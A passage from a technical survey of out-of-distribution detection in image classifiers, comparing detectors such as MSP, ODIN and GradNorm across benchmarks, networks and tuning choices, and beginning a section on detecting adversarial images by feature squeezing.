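| VIM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On near-OOD images, ODIN has a lower AUROC than the MSP in all four benchmarks, by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100, 3.1 on ImageNet-200 and 1.3 on ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD images, ODIN's AUROC is 2.8 points lower than the MSP's on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 4.2 points higher on the other three.

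The largest logit involves no pixel step, so comparing ODIN with it shows roughly what the step contributes. ODIN's near-OOD AUROC is 4.7, 1.2, 2.6 and 1.7 points lower than the largest logit's, in the order of the table's columns. Its far-OOD AUROC is 3.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and within 0.6 points on the other three. Most of ODIN's advantage over the MSP on far-OOD ImageNet images thus seems to come from the logits, as it did in several earlier experiments.

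With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is identical to the MSP. The hyperparameter search probably left out these values, because ODIN does five points worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10 even though the tuning images come from one of the two near-OOD sources. Allowing ε = 0 might avoid much of the loss, but only by giving up the input perturbation.

GradNorm does worse than the MSP on every near-OOD benchmark, and on CIFAR-10 it is not much better than guessing. It beats the MSP only on the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K, where ReAct and ASH do better still. The factorisation described earlier may explain the CIFAR-10 result. GradNorm is the feature norm times the distance of the prediction from uniform, and with ten classes that distance hardly varies among confident predictions. It is 1.8 for a top probability of 100% and 1.6 for 90% if the other nine classes share the rest equally. An unfamiliar image predicted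 at 90% therefore scores higher than a familiar one predicted at 100% if its feature vector is more than about 13% longer. Since the MSP works well on this network, the feature norm is probably the cause. Huang and colleagues got much better results on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet and other test sets, so GradNorm does not fail on every network.

Images that differ more in content from the familiar data are not always easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the MSP, the energy score, the largest logit, ODIN and GradNorm all detected far-OOD images slightly less well than near-OOD ones. The nearest-neighbour detector and VIM did better on the far-OOD images. An image of digits or texture may produce unusual features but still get an ordinary-looking prediction from the output layer.

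No detector in the table is best on every benchmark. On near-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour detector is best for CIFAR-10 and last for ImageNet-1K, while ASH is best for ImageNet-1K and ahead of only GradNorm for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, the best result is only 2.2 points above the MSP for near-OOD images but 10.5 points above it for far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

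Generalized ODIN, which must be trained with its own output layer, has the same weakness to a greater degree. Its far-OOD AUROC is 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.7% on CIFAR-100, higher than any detector in the table. Its near-OOD AUROC is 77.3% on ImageNet-200 and 70.8% on ImageNet-1K, five to six points below the MSP. It also lowers the classifier's accuracy by one to three points on the larger problems.

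Changing the training data improved near-OOD detection more than any perturbation of the input pixels did. AugMix, which trains on blends of each photograph with altered copies of it, raised the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5% for the MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH. Outlier exposure trains the network to give flat predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. It raised the near-OOD AUROC of the CIFAR-100 network from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the training outliers resembled TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.4%, which several post-hoc detectors match or beat.

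### Newer gradient and curvature methods

In 2026, Park, Jung and colleagues tested their curvature detector FOLD on the same four benchmarks and reported the results alongside OpenOOD's published figures. They averaged over all unfamiliar sets instead of separating near from far. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent. FPR95 follows OpenOOD's convention and is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged.

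| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 78.6 / 57.4 | 87.4 / 43.2 | 81.6 / 57.1 |
| ODIN | 86.3 / 63.8 | 79.5 / 58.5 | 87.1 / 47.2 | 83.6 / 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.2 / 27.5 | 81.7 / 56.2 | 88.5 / 40.4 | 82.6 / 48.8 |
| ASH | 77.4 / 81.6 | 79.8 / 61.4 | 89.3 / 42.3 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| FOLD | 92.5 / 29.4 | 81.9 / 51.6 | 88.7 / 40.3 | 85.7 / 48.4 |

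FOLD is the only method near the top in every column. On ImageNet-1K, ASH alone beats it by three points of AUROC and eleven points of FPR95. Combining FOLD with ASH gives 88.3% AUROC and 37.0% FPR95, so the curvature adds nothing to ASH there.

The pooled average can hide poor near-OOD detection. Each ImageNet benchmark has two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, and each CIFAR benchmark has two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets. On ImageNet-1K, ODIN's pooled AUROC is two points above the MSP's, even though ODIN does worse on the near-OOD sets. FOLD's four-point lead over the MSP on the same benchmark could likewise come mostly from far-OOD images.

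The same reservation applies to GradPCA, the gradient-subspace detector. Seleznova and colleagues call it consistent based on its average scores over six combinations of network and dataset, but a high average does not show how well it detects new classes that resemble the known ones. PRO's near-OOD results, given earlier, are reported separately, and its gains over the MSP came mainly on CIFAR-10.

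### ODIN on twenty held-out classes

The experiment with held-out CIFAR-100 classes mentioned earlier, from the original ODIN paper, already gave reason for caution. Liang and colleagues called the 80 known classes CIFAR-80 and the 20 held-out ones CIFAR-20, and ran the usual tests on three networks. The table gives the FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted, for the MSP and then for ODIN.

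| Network trained on CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | TinyImageNet, cropped |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 → 81.1 | 72.9 → 22.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 80.4 → 78.3 | 71.3 → 46.7 |
| WRN-40-4 | 82.4 → 78.4 | 68.3 → 34.3 |

The DenseNet accepted images from the held-out classes more often than TinyImageNet patches, by 11 percentage points with the MSP and by 58 with ODIN. ODIN thus helped most with the images that were already easier to reject. It raised AUROC on the held-out classes by only 1.2 or 1.3 points on each network.

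These figures overstate ODIN's performance because it was tuned on 1,000 images from the 20 held-out classes. Even so, the search chose a temperature of 1 and a tiny perturbation step, so ODIN tuned for new classes was nearly the same as the MSP.

Liang and colleagues also used each CIFAR dataset as the out-of-distribution set for the other. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the MSP accepted 57.1% of CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution, and ODIN accepted 47.2%. When they swapped the datasets, the figures were 81.8% and 81.4%.

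### Why near-OOD images are hard to detect

One reason near-OOD images are harder to detect is that they share the low-level structure of the training data. Steep changes in the output away from the data manifold can help detect an image only if it lies some distance off the manifold. Liang and colleagues treat CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 as lying on the same manifold, and they measured a statistical distance of 0.057 between the two, roughly half the distance for the shrunk TinyImageNet and LSUN images.

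Results from detectors that examine intermediate layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures, support this explanation. One version of the Mahalanobis detector combines features from several layers. In OpenOOD, its far-OOD AUROC ranged from 66.0% to 73.9% over the four benchmarks, which is poor but better than chance. Its near-OOD AUROC was close to chance on three of them, at 46.3% for CIFAR-100, 49.7% for ImageNet-1K and 54.3% for ImageNet-200. Another detector uses Gram matrices to find unusual activation patterns in the hidden layers. With the CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC fell from 73.4% on far-OOD images to 51.7% on near-OOD images.

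The unfamiliar classes also share high-level features with the known ones. Liang and colleagues compared the DenseNet's logits for an apple, which is a known class, with its logits for a red pepper, which is not. The two sets were much alike, each with a largest logit and two others close behind it, so neither the size of the largest logit nor the pattern of the others distinguished the pepper from the apple. The network was about equally unsure of both images.

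A network that is uncertain about familiar images can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. The DenseNet misclassified 21% of the CIFAR-80 test images. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects only 5% of them, so even if all the rejected images were misclassified, the detector would still accept about three-quarters of the misclassified images. It would then also accept any unfamiliar image that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of these. On CIFAR-10 the DenseNet's error rate was 4.8%, so a threshold at the same level could in principle reject all its mistakes. Liang and colleagues suggest that the difference in accuracy explains why the CIFAR-10 network detected CIFAR-100 images better than the CIFAR-100 network detected CIFAR-10 images.

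Confident mistakes are even harder to detect. If a network has learned to recognize dogs by their fur, ears and muzzle, a fox activates most of the same features, so the network may respond to it almost as it does to a dog. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, described in the first section, some new objects activated the familiar features more than the average known object did.

#### Sensitivity has to differ at equal scores

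ODIN's pixel step raises nearly every image's score, including the scores of near-OOD images. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out when raising all scores improves detection. Their own method moves feature vectors towards the known classes, but the algebra covers any change to a score. If there are no ties,

AUROC after − AUROC before = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled

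where each pair consists of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Suppose two familiar images score 5 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 75%. If the familiar images gain 1 and 1.5 and the unfamiliar ones gain 0.4 and 0.2, the new scores are 6 and 4.5 against 4.4 and 1.2, and the AUROC is 100%. If the unfamiliar image at 4 gains 2.5 instead, it ends at 6.5, above both familiar images, and the AUROC falls to 50%. All four scores went up in both cases.

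Wang and Xiao show that a small change affects AUROC only through pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs with equal starting scores. The rate at which AUROC changes is the density of these pairs multiplied by the average difference in gain between the two inputs. Near-OOD scores overlap heavily with familiar ones, so the density is high, and a slight difference in sensitivity can improve or worsen the ranking. A near-OOD image that uses the same features as a dog photograph with the same score will probably have a similar gradient. The average difference is then close to zero, and its sign may depend on the network.

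Liang and colleagues compared gradient norms at equal softmax scores. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the norms tended to be larger for in-distribution images, so a small perturbation raised the scores of those images more. The search selected only a tiny step for the 20 held-out classes, which suggests that this difference had nearly vanished there.

Wang and Xiao also prove that any deterministic change to a score that alters how it ranks images will lower AUROC for some pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. A change that preserves the ranking leaves AUROC the same. The proof uses two images whose order the change reverses. If the familiar distribution contains only the image that originally scored higher, and the unfamiliar distribution only the other, AUROC falls from 100% to zero. The result applies to ODIN, but such extreme distributions are a poor guide to how often it will fail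 in practice. Their experiments give better evidence of this. One rule raised AUROC on held-out data from the dataset used to choose it but, with the same settings, lowered AUROC on the target benchmarks, even though it did not change any image's predicted class.

#### Average sensitivity does rise

Networks still react somewhat differently to near-OOD images than to familiar ones. As described earlier, the loss curves more sharply for near-OOD images on average. Park, Jung and colleagues also plotted the trace of the loss Hessian for each image and described familiar images as clearly separated from unfamiliar ones. However, on CIFAR-100, FOLD flags about half the familiar images when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In their plots for the CIFAR-100 network, the traces of unfamiliar images formed two clusters, so the average does not describe a typical unfamiliar image well.

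### Familiar classes in a new style

In the tests so far, every familiar image comes from the same source as the training data. A deployed classifier will also see blurred photographs of dogs and cartoons of dogs, and since the label is still "dog", these are familiar images by the definition in the first section. Zhang and colleagues call a test that includes them full-spectrum detection. They add three groups of altered images to the familiar side of the ImageNet benchmarks and leave the unfamiliar side unchanged:

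- ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses a random sample of 10,000 images.
- ImageNet-R shows known objects in other styles, such as drawings.
- ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of photographs of the same classes, which differ slightly from the originals because of how researchers gathered them.

The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points on ImageNet-1K. The table shows three of these detectors. SHE compares the feature vector with a stored template for each class.

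| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

GradNorm loses less than the MSP and overtakes it on near-OOD images, but it still performs poorly there. The full-spectrum AUROC averages the AUROCs for ordinary and altered familiar images, weighted by the number of each. If altered images make up half of the familiar pool, which is roughly right for these collections, the near-OOD AUROC for altered images alone is about 46% for the MSP and 52% for GradNorm. Both are close to chance, so neither detector can tell a drawing of a known object from a photograph of an unknown one. On far-OOD images, the same estimate gives 59% for the MSP and 77% for GradNorm, so GradNorm still picks up some of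 what a restyled dog shares with an ordinary one when the alternative is a texture or a plant.

The scores therefore change about as much for a new style as for a new class. Similarly, in Hsu and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, described earlier, ODIN was far better at detecting quick drawings of known classes than photographs of new ones. In a full-spectrum test, the drawings it flagged would count as false alarms.

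Whether a detector should reject altered images of known objects depends on what it is for. Zhang and colleagues argue against rejecting them because people would not call a blurred dog an unknown object, and because rejection throws away the classifier's ability to handle such images. But the ResNet-50 handles them badly. It classified 76.2% of the ordinary test images correctly and 54.4% of the mixed pool, which implies about one in three of the altered images alone. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may be glad to have most of the altered images rejected, but someone looking for new species in wildlife photographs would get many blurry pictures of known ones.

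Some training methods can reduce the problem. AugMix raised the near-OOD full-spectrum AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% for the MSP, from 62.7% to 67.1% for GradNorm and from 61.2% to 69.7% for SHE, the best result Zhang and colleagues report for this setting. On far-OOD images, however, AugMix lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 83.5% to 81.3%, and PixMix lowered it to 70.0%. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop of any detector, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

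The choice of features also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues tested two large pre-trained models in place of the supervised network, scoring images with the MSP or the largest logit. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, beat a supervised transformer of the same size on near- and far-OOD images in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD comparison was inconclusive.

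## How model, tuning and test-set construction change the results

OpenOOD tests every detector with the same networks, tuning images and test sets. This makes its comparisons fair, but the results depend on those choices. A detector that performs well in one setup can perform poorly with a different network, a different tuning method or a cleaner test set.

### The same detector on different networks

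The GradNorm paper, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, shows how much network size affects the detector's performance. Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on five networks from one family, all trained on ImageNet, and averaged the results over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Layers | Width | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | standard | 56.9% | 84.2% |
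| 101 | standard | 55.8% | 84.6% |
| 50 | triple | 61.7% | 81.9% |
| 152 | double | 61.8% | 81.3% |
| 101 | triple | 66.2% | 78.9% |

Tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised FPR95 by ten points, while increasing the depth from 50 to 101 layers at standard width changed it by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that an oversized network makes the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. They tested one network of each size, so some of the difference could be due to chance, but all three wide networks did worse than both standard ones.

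Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much results vary by chance. They trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. All five had accuracies between 74.3% and 74.5%. Huang and colleagues had tested one DenseNet-121 on the same four unfamiliar datasets, so the average FPR95 can be compared between the two papers.

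| Detector | Huang and colleagues, one network | Fang and colleagues, mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| ODIN | 53.2% | 57.2% |
| Energy | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| GradNorm | 41.0% | 71.7% |

GradNorm is the best of the four detectors in one column and the worst in the other. The seed can't be the main reason for this difference, because GradNorm's average stayed between 69% and 75% on all five networks. The two experiments must differ in something that hardly affects the other three detectors, perhaps the training procedure, the image size or the code.

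For some detectors the seed matters a great deal. RankFeat removes the strongest component of a network's feature matrix before computing a score. On iNaturalist its FPR95 was 46.6% with one of the five networks and 84.7% with another. The energy score had 60.9% and 53.3% on the same two networks, so which detector was better depended on which network was used. Fang and colleagues recommend combining the outputs of several networks. With four networks, RankFeat's average FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 63.1% to 40.9%. GradNorm improved much less, from 71.7% to 67.2% over the four datasets, and the combination needs four times the computation. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) points out a similar problem in earlier work on text, which mostly ranked detectors on a single model.

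Architecture can also reverse a ranking. On the DenseNets, ODIN's average AUROC was 86.7%, against 82.1% for the MSP. Fang and colleagues also trained three T2T-ViT-14 vision transformers, on which ODIN had 80.5% and the MSP 83.6%. The energy score dropped to 73.9%. ODIN at a high temperature and the energy score both depend on the size of the logits, which seems to have been less informative in the transformers.

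#### Pre-training

Large pre-trained models help some detectors and not others. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested eleven detection methods on a range of ImageNet networks. Networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K were better at detection, mainly with detectors that use the feature vector. Transformers pre-trained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet were among the most accurate classifiers in the survey but surprisingly poor at detection. The best combination was the Mahalanobis detector on a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, but on other networks this detector often did worse than others.

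A detector that works on one model can fail on another. Given plain black, white and grey images, such as a broken camera might produce, the Mahalanobis detector rejected all of them on the pre-trained transformer but accepted all of them on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The MSP rejected them all on both models.

#### Training recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, using eight out-of-distribution datasets. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to that of the standard training recipe (76.2%), then declined slightly at higher accuracies. A network trained with AugMix had an accuracy of 77.6% and an AUROC of 89.7%, averaged over the detectors. A network trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training photograph into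 another, had a similar accuracy (78.6%) but an average AUROC of only 79.7%.

The kind of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than the choice of either one alone. Near-OOD images partly hide the effect of the pairing because nearly every detector does poorly on them. With those images excluded, the pairing accounted for 33%.

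GradNorm was at or near its best on the standard training recipe, as were ReAct, ASH and several others. Krumpl and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers developed these detectors on networks trained this way and fitted them to those networks' peculiarities. Some modern recipes, including CutMix, compress the features and leave fewer active. GradNorm multiplies its score by the size of the features, so such recipes would be expected to affect it. Detectors that compare distances or patterns of features varied less from recipe to recipe.

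The Gram-matrix detector ranked second on average in this study, although its near-OOD results in OpenOOD were close to chance. The two evaluations used different test sets and different code. Krumpl and colleagues chose an implementation that follows the original method and uses the intermediate layers.

### Tuning with and without the test data

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and step size on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar test set. Two settings can hardly overfit 1,000 images, but tuning them to each kind of unfamiliar data gave ODIN an advantage. They could switch off the pixel step for cropped LSUN images, where it worsens detection.

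Hsu and colleagues chose ODIN's step size using only in-distribution images. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and cropped TinyImageNet images, ODIN's FPR95 was then 52.2%, compared with the 4.3% that Liang and colleagues had reported. Differences between the networks explain part of this gap, because the MSP also did worse in the later experiment. But ODIN's FPR95 was about one-eighth of the MSP's in the original experiment, and it was no lower than the MSP's when ODIN was tuned without out-of-distribution images.

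Tuning on a different unfamiliar dataset can do much less harm. With the settings chosen for cropped TinyImageNet, ODIN on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet still accepted only about a third as many cropped LSUN images as the MSP did. But both datasets consist of patches cut from photographs, so this is an easy test.

OpenOOD tunes on separate unfamiliar images, but its search for ODIN seems to have left out a step size of zero, which may be one reason ODIN did worse than the MSP there on near-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues also left out zero when they applied OpenOOD's protocol to ImageNet. They tried temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1000 and step sizes of 0.0014 and 0.0028, so ODIN had to perturb the pixels even if every step made detection worse for a given network.

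The PRO results are open to a similar doubt, because Chen and colleagues chose the method's settings on the benchmark's own evaluation set. With an ordinary ImageNet network, PRO beat the MSP on near-OOD inputs by less than one point of AUROC, and the tuning could account for all of that lead. Tuning is a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10, where the lead was much larger.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test sets

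An image usually counts as out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier only if it shows none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by eye for 400 random images from each of the popular test sets, leaving out unclear cases. The table gives the share that showed an ImageNet class.

| Test set | Images with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
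| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from single photographs, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures or an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

Out-of-distribution test images that also contain an object from a training class penalise good detectors. In one photograph, a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, hangs in front of some oranges, which are. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which the benchmark counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as a success.

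To estimate roughly how much these errors distort the measures, suppose that a perfect detector treats hidden known objects like ordinary familiar images and rejects everything else. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it would also accept 95% of the 59.5% of Places images that show a known class, so its FPR95 would be about 56.5%. On SSB-hard, its AUROC would be about 79%, because it could only guess on the 41.6% of images that show a known class. Real detectors can do better than this by rejecting known objects that are small or partly hidden.

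By this calculation, GradNorm's 60.9% on Places with the main ImageNet network is not far from the perfect detector's figure. The 0.00% that Wu and colleagues reported on Places for compressed gradients looks even stranger, because if they used the same collection, their detector also rejected every image in it that shows a known class. SSB-hard is also half of OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet, which may be one reason no detector there beat the MSP by more than 2.2 points.

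Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the images with known classes and retesting a vision transformer. On Places, the FPR95 of the MSP fell by 19.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis detector by 26.3. On Species, the drops were 25.6 and 33.2 points. Cleaning therefore widened the Mahalanobis detector's lead over the MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test ODIN or GradNorm, so it is unclear how much cleaning would change the comparison between those two.

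Their replacement is NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. It has 64 classes, and they inspected it image by image. Even on clean data, difficulty varies widely by class. The best combination in the survey accepted as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it mostly classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

### A trained class labelled as unfamiliar

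The ImageNet sets contain familiar objects by accident. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a case in which an entire training class ended up among the unfamiliar inputs. This was discovered in an audit of a detector that measures how a transformer responds to changes in its attention heads, the parallel units that relate parts of an input to one another.

1. Run the network once as usual, and 25 more times with a different fixed selection of attention heads switched off each time.
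2. For each of the 25 altered runs, record how far the feature vector moved and how much its length changed.
3. For all 26 runs, record a distance from the feature vector to the centres of the known classes. Also record how often the nearest centre changed. This makes 77 numbers per input.
4. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the 77 numbers of the familiar training inputs, all classes together. The score of a new input is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

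Balachandran tested the method on Tobacco, a collection of documents sorted into classes such as memos, forms and résumés, with memos as the near-OOD class. The AUROC averaged 32.6% over five seeds and was below 50% for every seed. Two standard detectors on the feature vectors also did badly, with 55.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 63.4% for the nearest neighbour. Yet a linear classifier given the labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly.

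The network had trained on memos, and step 4 fitted its Gaussian to inputs that included them. The detector therefore correctly scored memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as failure. If memos had been typical documents, the AUROC would have been near 50%. The lower figure means that memos lay closer to the centre of the training data than the documents they were compared with.

Balachandran corrected the benchmark in two ways. The quick way was to keep the network and replace memos with advertisements, a class the network had never seen, which gave an AUROC of 93.6%. The thorough way was to remove memos from the training data and train new networks. The detector then reached 91.1% on memos, compared with 93.7% for the Mahalanobis distance on the feature vectors. Three other classes, each held out in the same way, gave between 81.8% and 89.1%. The method that the detector extends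 was originally tested on a correctly held-out class, so the error was specific to this split.

#### A test for such leaks

The contrast between the labelled classifier and the detectors suggests a test that needs no retraining. It compares two AUROCs on the stored feature vectors:

- that of a linear classifier trained with labels to separate the familiar from the supposedly unfamiliar inputs;
- the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors, which see only familiar inputs.

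The test reports a suspected leak if the first is at least 95% and the second is below 65%. The reasoning is that training teaches a network to separate its own classes, so a trained class will be easy to pick out with labels, while a new class that resembles the known ones may not be.

Balachandran checked the test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks, missing only the CIFAR-10 class "cat" on two occasions, and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. The most convincing evidence is that the better detector's AUROC rose from 25–78% to 81–100% when the leaked class was removed from the data used to fit the detectors and nothing else changed. These higher figures don't show how well the detectors recognise new classes, because the networks had still trained on the leaked class.

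The labelled classifier scored at least 94% in all 52 settings, and dropping its condition would not change any decision, so the decisions depended only on whether the detector score was low. The condition did matter once, in a separate check on text. A new newsgroup was so hard to detect that the better detector scored only 57%, but the labelled classifier's score of 91% did not meet the condition, so the test correctly raised no alarm.

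Balachandran then applied the test to 24 common pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, using the same four networks. It raised one false alarm, for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, where the two AUROCs were 95.3% and 63.5%. That pair is hard because many CIFAR-10 images resemble CIFAR-100 classes, but the transformer passed on it with 91.9%. None of the 18 far-OOD pairs raised an alarm. Pairs made from two separate datasets don't put a trained class into the fitted data, so the audit mainly shows that the test rarely raises false alarms.

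A clean result doesn't prove that a test set is sound, either. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images are familiar by the definition in the first section, yet it passed as unfamiliar data for both CIFAR-10 networks. The test therefore misses the kind of error that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. It also detected the original memo leak in only two of five seeds when applied to the feature vectors. The signal was much clearer with the 77 numbers, but there the test raised false alarms on three of five matched clean classes.

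### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of detectors first requires several networks, covering more than one architecture, training recipe and seed. It also helps to compare the detectors on each network separately. On iNaturalist, the energy score's FPR95 varied by eight points across the five DenseNets of Fang and colleagues. ODIN beat it by only one to three points, but did so on all five networks. On SUN, the energy score beat ODIN on all five. Reporting only each detector's average and spread would have hidden both patterns.

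The detector's settings should be chosen using familiar data or unfamiliar classes that the test never uses, and the search should include no perturbation as an option. Any class treated as unfamiliar must be absent from both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector.

Clean test images now exist for ImageNet. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes ImageNet-OOD, a second hand-checked set alongside NINCO, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the error for each class and scoring simple synthetic images as passed or failed, so that a failure on black images isn't hidden in an average.

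A measure of how close the unfamiliar data are should not depend on a detector. Balachandran withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of his paper, that the gap between the labelled classifier and the detectors grows as the unfamiliar data come closer. The correlation was −0.79 when he measured closeness with a detection score, but −0.035 with an independent measure. A similar objection applies to OpenOOD, which groups the ImageNet sets by how hard they are for detectors.

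A detector that perturbs the network should have to beat a plain distance between feature vectors from the same network. On the corrected benchmarks, the attention-head detector did worse than the Mahalanobis distance in ten of twelve settings. Of the 77 numbers, the part that records how far the feature vector moved measures the response to the perturbation most directly, but it was the least useful part in all nine settings where Balachandran compared them.

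## Detecting adversarial inputs by their response to noise and squeezing

An adversarial example is an image altered to fool the network, unlike the unfamiliar inputs in the earlier sections, which came from other datasets. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define it as an input that is close to a natural one but receives a different label. Closeness can be measured by the largest change in any pixel value, the number of changed pixels, or the Euclidean length of the whole change, called the L2 distortion.

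By the definition in the first section, an altered photograph of a dog is still familiar, because it still shows a dog. It is worth flagging because the classifier gets it wrong, often with great confidence. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured an average top probability of 92% for ordinary test images in a CIFAR-10 DenseNet. The average was 97% to 98% for images altered with Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which they had set to produce confident errors. The MSP would rank these altered images as more familiar than the unaltered ones.

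### Why altered images seemed easy to recognise

Attackers usually look for a small change to an image so that it will be invisible. The smallest change that alters the predicted label leaves the image just across a decision boundary. Since networks tolerate random noise on natural images fairly well, a small disturbance should leave the prediction for a clean image unchanged but push an adversarial image back across the boundary.

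In a made-up example, a two-class classifier gives a clean photograph a "dog" logit 8 higher than its "cat" logit, which is a 99.97% probability of "dog". An attacker alters the photograph so that the "cat" logit leads by 0.5, which is a 62% probability of "cat". Noise that shifts the difference between the logits by up to 2 in either direction leaves the clean photograph above 99.7% "dog", but it can move the altered one anywhere between 18% and 92% "cat".

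This reasoning assumes that the attacker stops at the boundary. A slightly larger change could also give "cat" a lead of 8, and the noise would then make no visible difference.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how far adversarial images lie from the decision boundary. In a CIFAR-10 network, natural images were slightly closer to the nearest boundary, at an average distance of 0.27, than images altered by a standard iterative attack, at 0.37. On the straight line from a natural image to its altered copy, the label changed 43% of the way along on average, so the attack had gone well past the boundary.

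They concluded that distance to the boundary can't explain why adversarial images are detectable, and proposed that direction does. An altered image lies far closer to its original than to any other image. In one test, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the next nearest image. Adding noise to the altered image therefore tends to raise the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class. Noise around a natural image has no such preferred direction. However, the original class never became the most probable, so adding noise doesn't generally restore the right label.

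### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues observe that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide a perturbation. Their detector removes some of that detail with two kinds of "squeezer" and checks whether the prediction changes.

Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For i bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds, and divides by the same number. With 3 bits, 0.40 and 0.42 both become 0.43, so a change of 0.02 disappears. But 0.35 becomes 0.29 and 0.37 becomes 0.43, so the same change can grow to 0.14 if it crosses a rounding threshold.

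Smoothing replaces each value with a typical value from its surroundings. In a window containing 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the median filter returns 0.3, because Xu and colleagues take the larger of the two middle values. This removes the outlier of 1.0. For colour photographs, they add a filter that averages similar patches from a wider area. Rounding works best against tiny changes to many pixels, and the median filter against large changes to a few.

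The detector works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the class probabilities.
2. Make two or three squeezed copies and run the classifier on each.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. The largest of these sums is the score, which lies between 0 and 2.
4. Flag the image as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the ordinary images used to choose it exceed it.

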